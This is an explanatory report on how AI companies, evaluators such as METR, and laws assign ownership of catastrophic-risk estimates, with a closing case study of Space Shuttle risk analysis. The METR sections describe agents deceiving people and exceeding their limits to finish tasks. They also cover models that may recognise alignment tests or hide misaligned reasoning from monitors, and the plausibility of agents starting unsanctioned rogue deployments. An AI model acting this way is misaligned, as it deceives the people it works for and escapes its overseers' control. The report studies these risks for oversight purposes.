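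Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to give an evaluator a fuller picture. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. The reported dispute was about communication with METR, not a finding by the Safety Advisory Group, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for rejecting one of the group's risk judgements.

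The dismissals raise doubts about how safely staff can take a disagreement outside the company. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation or raise concerns about how OpenAI applies it. But an employee who thinks a residual risk estimate is too low has no right to a second assessment, and the leadership that accepts the risk also appoints the group that assesses it. Outside evaluators are among the few independent parties an employee could turn to, and OpenAI controls what its staff may share with them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, staff may start leaving doubts out of the reports that the advisory group relies on, without the group or the chief executive knowing.

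## METR: outside reviews of the companies' estimates

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) produced most of the published outside reviews of these estimates. It is a non-profit that tests frontier AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It spun out of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, in December 2023. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

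In most of its reviews, METR checks whether the evidence supports a company's risk argument. In May 2026 it also published its own estimate, based on evidence from four companies.

### Two reviews that agreed with Anthropic

METR first reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It had the unredacted text, a draft of the internal Stress-Testing Team's review and sample data from alignment tests. It also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

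Anthropic initially told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Over several drafts, METR's list of objections fell from 23 to 12, though some of the 12 were new.

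METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might act on misaligned aims without writing any reasoning about them, so tests that relied on its written reasoning could miss those aims. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the full text and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but makes two major objections. The first is that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and those tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour. The second is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself,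 and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

Both reviews also cover one small aggregation step. Anthropic had divided sabotage into routes to harm, nine in the pilot and eight for Opus 4.6, and argued that if every route contributed little risk, sabotage risk was low overall. METR rated that step separately, found it sufficiently argued and agreed with it. But "little" is again a rating in words rather than numbers, so combining eight such ratings doesn't show how large the total risk is.

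The estimates for the different routes also rest on shared claims. One was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR said it was "uncertain" about this. If the claim is false, the estimates for several routes could all be too low. METR still accepted the overall rating, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

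### Inadequate evidence for a conclusion METR shared

METR's third review, published on May 8, covered the automated R&D section of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers and so could not fully automate AI research. From this it concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based the first claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

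METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the capability in or out. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged them towards low answers.
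- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

The follow-up could have biased the result even if nobody felt pressured to change an answer. Employees who had misread the question got a chance to correct answers that were too high, but not ones that were too low. METR rated this a minor problem and saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

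METR found two further gaps in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research was an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate it closely.

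METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating. It still agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This agreement is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but the criticism concerns Anthropic's method, which might have given a more dangerous model the same rating. The public track record also accumulated only after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

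METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. Anthropic explained the missing survey answer, and METR expected it to correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore published both its original review and an updated one, which drops one significant and one minor objection. The corrections improved the description of the survey, but the survey itself remained weak, and METR's verdict was the same in both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

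### Reviewing a report in sections

Outside review is mostly an aim in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review. The requirement is firmer for "highly capable" models, for which Anthropic plans to submit its Risk Reports to at least one outside party who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested".

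Models count as highly capable if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also count if AI progress has doubled its earlier pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, so its estimate of one risk helps determine whether outsiders must check its reports.

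That estimate has been close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

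In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's published evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

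The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review before the threshold makes one compulsory, and it has a role in approving the reviewers. The policy lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers according to their expertise, which is sensible because METR does not claim to be able to judge a chapter on weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

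METR's *Updates* page shows how much of the two Risk Reports METR has covered:

| Part of the Risk Report | METR review of the February report | METR review of the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | None, but METR reviewed the separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | October 20 |
| Automated R&D | May 8 | November 5 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | None | None |
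| Overall risk assessment | None | None |

No other organisation appears to have published a review of the overall assessment either. When outside reviewers divide a report by expertise, they can leave the same gap that exists inside the company. A biologist could find the weapons chapters sound and METR could find the others sound, without anyone checking whether the four risks together are acceptable.

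Links between chapters can also fall outside every reviewer's task. A reviewer who doubts the automated R&D estimate, for example, has reason to revisit the sabotage estimate that depends on it. METR reviewed both chapters of the August report, so it could make that connection, although Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of the misalignment chapter "relatively lightweight". In principle, Anthropic could easily close the gap by asking one reviewer to read every chapter and the other reviewers' findings, and to assess only the total risk estimate.

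Companies may not yet have total risk estimates complete enough for outsiders to review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no company makes public safety claims covering all the important questions about loss of control, which is only one part of catastrophic risk. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of mainly verifying what companies assert.

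### METR's own estimate from four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each developer as a whole and combining the results into an estimate for the industry. METR's first attempt was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The report concerns "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, and covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16.

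METR assembled the evidence in four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, adding its own tests and published research. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

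METR then sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under each heading.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and company information about internal use | They could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy and stealth |
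| Motive: might they attempt harm? | Known incidents, training incentives and company experiments | They often deceived people or exceeded their limits to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Details of company monitoring, tests of models without written reasoning, and a METR researcher's trial of Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and models still needed readable reasoning for hard tasks |

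A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so a shortage of any one limits the risk. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This upper limit is useful, but it assumes the company investigates in time.

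One advance in capability can also worsen two of the three factors at once, because a more capable agent has greater means and may be harder to monitor. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its estimate for February and March was therefore already becoming outdated when it was published on May 19, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

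METR gave its conclusion in words, which can hide disagreements, as Murray and colleagues object. "Plausibly" could mean many things here. If a reader takes it to mean a 10% chance for each factor, given the others, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If another reader takes it to mean 60%, the chance is about 22%:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, and 60% × 60% × 60% ≈ 22%

Both readers could agree with METR's sentence and still want very different safeguards. METR would have had little data to base a number on, particularly for motive, but a wide range would have shown how uncertain the estimate was.

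METR acknowledges that the terms of the exercise weakened accountability. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without the public knowing. A company with alarming results could therefore easily withdraw, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

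An industry-wide estimate shows the public a shared danger, but the lack of comparisons also means that no executive has to accept or reject a figure for their own company. Someone compiles the industry-wide estimate, but it has no risk owner in ISO's sense because nobody has authority over all four companies.

### Control over the conclusion but not the evidence

METR has gained more control over what it publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews but did not. For the November work, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

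For its review of Anthropic, METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but left it free to share its main conclusions about risk. A reviewer with deeper access can learn more, but the company also has more to redact, so METR's best-informed estimate is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

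Sam McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and so one of the two people who approve its Risk Reports. In a reply reported by Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the investigation required redactions but suggests that Congress ask for the full version. Someone with public duties who read it in confidence could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details.

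Cotra argues for publishing the evidence partly so that outsiders can judge METR itself. If evaluators review a company from the inside and publish only their verdict, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can be a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

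The objection about authority is the strongest of these. METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement, since it publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic held a veto over the review. But METR depends on companies for access and on their employees being free to talk to it, and that freedom was at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. If METR had found the risk from Opus 4.6 unacceptable in May, it could only have published that finding, with Anthropic's permission, and the model was already on sale.

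METR can therefore compile an estimate and criticise someone else's, but it cannot approve a release or stop one. If its judgement is wrong, the main consequence it faces is damage to its reputation. If a rating that METR endorsed turned out to be badly wrong, Anthropic's executives could cite the endorsement in their defence, and METR could cite the limits of what it had seen. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the executives but doesn't require them to explain afterwards how much they relied on METR.

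## What company frameworks and AI laws say about ownership

A company's written promises partly determine what outsiders can demand of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the promises of twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers, working at SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (missing) to 100% (exemplary). Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

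Governance had the widest gap between the typical framework and the best available practice. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would score 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would yield only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, but that good methods for analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. A company can name a risk owner without waiting for better methods.

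| What the framework should provide | Highest score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Eight companies scored 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta scored 25% and ten companies scored 0% |
| A senior risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Nine companies scored 0% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies scored 10% or less |
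| A central team that coordinates all AI risk management | NVIDIA, 50% | Nine companies scored 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, so companies describe that decision much better than they describe who owns the risk. The central team in the last row has the role closest to compiling a total, but almost no company promises such a team. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each had a way of tracking risks, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell how any of them combined the data.

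Amazon's reporting rule has the same gap as OpenAI's thresholds. The evaluation team must tell three senior people, including the chief security officer, about any result above a critical threshold, but the rule doesn't cover several results that each fall just below one.

Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges the decision-makers. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer approves the Risk Report with the chief executive, which is first-line work. The policy creates no post of similar rank to challenge the estimate. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, but the company's leaders can decide without it.

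### What scoring documents can show

A company with a low score may manage risk badly or may just write little down, and one with a high score may break its promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. They also checked only whether a commitment existed, so a company could score well for having a threshold that was far too high to catch anything.

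For example, the Anthropic policy that earned the highest governance score dates from May 2025. That same month, the company began an eleven-month period without biological filters on its feedback platforms, a gap nobody could have found by reading the policy. The scores also predate Anthropic's Risk Reports, because the researchers assessed the version of the policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

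Some of the best commitments came from companies that don't build the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they publish. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, and SaferAI had helped write its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers more than the frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence on nine companies up to June 3, and five of them answered its survey. For governance and accountability, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and failed the other four, including xAI.

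Those grades mainly reflect each company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. On whistleblowing, the panel could compare policy with behaviour, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for instance, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This matters for a risk estimate because employees are usually the people most likely to know that it is too low.

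The experts assessed decision-making separately and criticized four companies. OpenAI's leaders can override its advisory group. Google DeepMind has no clear decision-making authority, and Meta's board has no stated power over releases. xAI has no defined decision-maker and no oversight body, which makes its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel finished before July's cybersecurity incidents, so its grades for Anthropic and OpenAI don't reflect them.

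### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April, is the newest listed on the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. It added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe but still significant harm. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for misalignment and AI research.

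Meta published a new framework in the same month. Its approval chain, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, names more people than Google DeepMind's.

| Job | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Run the assessment | Staff "across all levels of the organization" | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer |
| Review the residual risk | "The appropriate governance function" | Research or product teams, and reviewers from several disciplines as needed |
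| Accept the risk | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer |
| Oversee the system | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | The board oversees compliance |

An outsider can't tell whether any of Google's committees is a risk owner. The internal arrangement may still be sensible, since a company that large could reasonably send different releases to different committees. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three councils that could approve a response to a dangerous capability, but Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function".

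*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, generally welcomes the new version but calls its governance section thin. The section doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The researcher also wants more detail on how the company will assess the overall risk from its models and recommends something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

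Meta's chain makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. Its weakness is that the Chief AI Officer oversees all evaluation and mitigation and then approves the release, so the person who accepts the estimate is judging work they supervised. At OpenAI, one executive also makes the final decision, but a separate group reviews the evidence first.

Google DeepMind decides whether to accept risk separately for each level, much as OpenAI does. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company deems its risk acceptable, even if the model is just short of all of them. If it reaches a level, the company decides whether safeguards have reduced that risk enough. One sentence in the framework could support a joint judgement, since it refers to the increase in likelihood of harm "for the T/CCLs the model has reached" (T/CCLs covers both kinds of level), but the company provides no method for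 combining the risks from different levels.

Google DeepMind recognises in its framework that the levels interact. It says that the ability to speed up AI research can worsen both misuse and misalignment, and that someone who steals a highly capable model could use it to reach other dangerous capabilities. But as at OpenAI, nobody has a stated duty to revise the other estimates when one changes.

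### xAI and the argument against safety departments

Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that Elon Musk had said xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Musk made the remark in February, when xAI was losing senior staff. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of them was Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety. Former employees told The Verge, a technology news site, that little safety work remained, and one called safety "a dead org". Mowshowitz posted some of these quotations, and Musk replied.

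Mowshowitz reproduces Musk's reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and contrasted this with a "fake department with no power" that exists to calm outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams but make the safest car and the safest rocket. The later paraphrase is fair, although Musk was defending the lack of a safety department against critics, not announcing a policy.

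Part of this view is reasonable, because a safety department without authority can write reports that nobody acts on, and having one may encourage engineers to treat safety as someone else's work. The people who build a system often know its faults best and can fix them soonest. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA their highest score for risk culture because it builds risk awareness into the daily work of its engineers and product managers. Musk's complaint about powerless departments also applies to any advisory group that executives can ignore.

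Mowshowitz agrees that people who improve a model's capabilities should consider safety a large part of their own job. But companies also make everyone responsible for security and cost control, and they still employ specialists in both. He also disputes Musk's examples, since SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams, and Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team. The SpaceX example is stronger, because a team like Tesla's may deal mainly with workplace accidents.

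The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues tested something close to Musk's proposal. Making every coder responsible for the whole system worked much less well than appointing one safety lead. Engineers may behave differently from AI agents, but someone still has to combine their estimates, however careful they are with their own components.

xAI's own framework, from August 2025, is closer to the conventional view than Musk is. It provides for designated risk owners who must reduce the risks assigned to them, although it leaves open who decides on a release. There are also allegations that staff could not do this job even when they tried. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats a former employee's claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*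 (2026), the engineer Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. These are claims by former staff, most of them anonymous, and Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to improve speed. If Kim's account is right, the company had an employee who took responsibility for safety, as Musk says everyone should, and dismissed him for it.

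### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are meeting those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

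That chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. Signatories can adapt the arrangement to their own structure, but the Code presumes that they comply if they assign the jobs like this:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or to another independent body.
- Ownership goes to executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers below them.
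- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or other oversight body whether the process is adequate.

Under the Code, the people who create a risk therefore also own it, which is the sound part of Musk's argument. The Code adds an executive who has no product to launch and can challenge them. Neither Anthropic's pair of approvers nor Meta's Chief AI Officer fits this model neatly, because Anthropic's officer both approves releases and monitors the policy, and Meta's officer both supervises the assessment and accepts its result.

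Before a signatory goes ahead with a model, it must compare the risks with acceptance criteria that it set in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in its evidence. It must then determine that each systemic risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. If it can't, it may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk. The Code lets each company choose how to judge the overall risk from the separate ones, and a company could meet the requirement with a carefully argued paragraph or a single sentence.

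Signatories must justify their decision in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must also keep records of the main risk decisions for at least ten years. Those records could be important after an accident because they would show what the owner knew and which estimate they accepted.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company pays, so the executive who owned the risk faces no penalty under the Act. By contrast, banking regulators in some countries can hold a named manager personally responsible.

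### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the process. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

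SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of models it uses internally, normally every three months. The company must disclose its findings, but the law doesn't require anyone to combine them. A company could comply in full by sending separate summaries for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law doesn't require it to name the person who accepted the risk, either.

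The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework remains unclear. Because the law enforces each company's own promises, a company that commits to estimating its total risk every year can be fined for failing to do so, while one that promises only to consider its risks "as appropriate" is much harder to catch in a violation. The law might therefore discourage companies from making the most useful commitments.

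Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for legal compliance. The GovAI researcher thinks this was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to do the same. Separate documents can also cover different risks. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. Anthropic promises an overall risk assessment in that policy, so the assessment can omit two risks that the company tracks for regulators.

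New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its provisions on frameworks and internal governance closely follow California's. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which is easier to establish than whether its risk estimate was right.

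### Proposals from late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) considered Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and pointed out that it was unclear what such access would mean in practice. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, went further and outlined legislation that would require developers to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. The government would then share the approval decision, which companies now make alone.

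A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, gave the government a weaker role. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would shift the burden of proof from the developer, who bears it in a safety case, to officials who know much less about the model. The draft also would not require evaluators to be licensed, so the quality of an outside assessment could depend heavily on whom the company chose.

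A legal duty to assess risk doesn't by itself produce a judgement of the combined risk, as Anthropic's four separate ratings show. A federal law would need to require that judgement and identify the person who must make it.

### Which texts require a total

| Text | What someone must judge | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Each threat model and the overall risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
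| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk | The company decides, with executives as risk owners |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Each category in which a model crosses a threshold | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Each capability level a model reaches | An unnamed governance function |
| Meta's framework | Each risk domain | The Chief AI Officer |
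| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the company's own framework covers | Nobody named in the law |

Only Anthropic's policy and the EU Code require a judgement of overall risk, and neither prescribes a method for reaching it. The Code is stricter, because a signatory may not go ahead unless the overall risk is acceptable, whereas Anthropic can decide that the benefits justify the risk. The Code also applies to OpenAI and Google, which have signed it but whose own frameworks assess each risk category separately. The AI Office can therefore ask each company how it combines those assessments into an overall judgement, and which executive is responsible for it.

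## The Space Shuttle: subsystem analyses without a total

NASA had to combine separate risk findings long before AI developers did. Its Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011, and different project offices and contractors were responsible for the crewed orbiter, main engines, solid-fuel boosters and external fuel tank. The Challenger accident in January 1986 and the Columbia accident in February 2003 each killed all seven people on board. The investigators of both accidents examined how NASA had judged the risk of flying.

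### Thousands of risks accepted one at a time

NASA's engineers analysed the Shuttle mainly by failure modes and effects analysis. They took each component, listed the ways it could fail and worked out what each failure would do to the vehicle. Components with the most serious failures went on a Critical Items List. If NASA could not redesign or replace a component on the list, it granted a waiver, which was written permission to fly with the component unchanged.

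According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the list had grown to 5,396 hazards. Of these, 4,222 were in the class where a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

Each waiver could be reasonable on its own, but the total risk depends on how many there are. If, for illustration, each of the 3,233 waived items had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Shuttle on a given flight, together they would destroy it about once in 309 flights. If each chance were one in 100,000, that would rise to about once in 31 flights. An engineer writing a single waiver would struggle to tell those two chances apart, and the waivers gave reasons in words, so nobody could add up the risks.

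After Challenger, a National Research Council committee spent 14 months reviewing this system. The Columbia board later quoted passages in which the committee called the waiver decisions subjective and found that the written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Council also recommended more use of probabilistic risk assessment.

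In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts first define the outcome they care about, such as the loss of the crew and vehicle. They list the events that could start a path to it and draw an event tree for each, with a branch wherever a system might work or fail. For each system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then add failure rates from tests and flights to the trees and combine them using the multiplication and addition rules in the worked example. This produces a total, a range of uncertainty and a ranking of the largest contributors. NASA's earlier qualitative analyses could not produce a total. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues write in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that those analyses made "risk aggregation impossible".

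NASA had tried such calculations in the Apollo era. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) recount that the results were very pessimistic about the chance of a successful mission, and that NASA used the method much more after Challenger.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

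The same disagreement existed over single components. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

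The Marshall engineers reported to that management, so the estimate became more than 300 times smaller within one reporting line.

To assess the boosters, NASA's range safety officer counted failures in earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might achieve better than 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

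Feynman does not trace how the two figures circulated, but his account suggests that nobody had to reconcile them because the launch decision did not depend on either. At a Flight Readiness Review, managers considered the known problems and the arguments for flying with them, and often accepted a problem because earlier flights had survived it. They could approve every item without stating the risk of the whole flight. The officials' remark about success comes from a 1985 safety analysis for missions carrying plutonium power supplies, which served a different purpose.

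The flight record could not show which risk estimate was right either. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of such a run was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so a manager and an engineer could each take the record as support for their own estimate.

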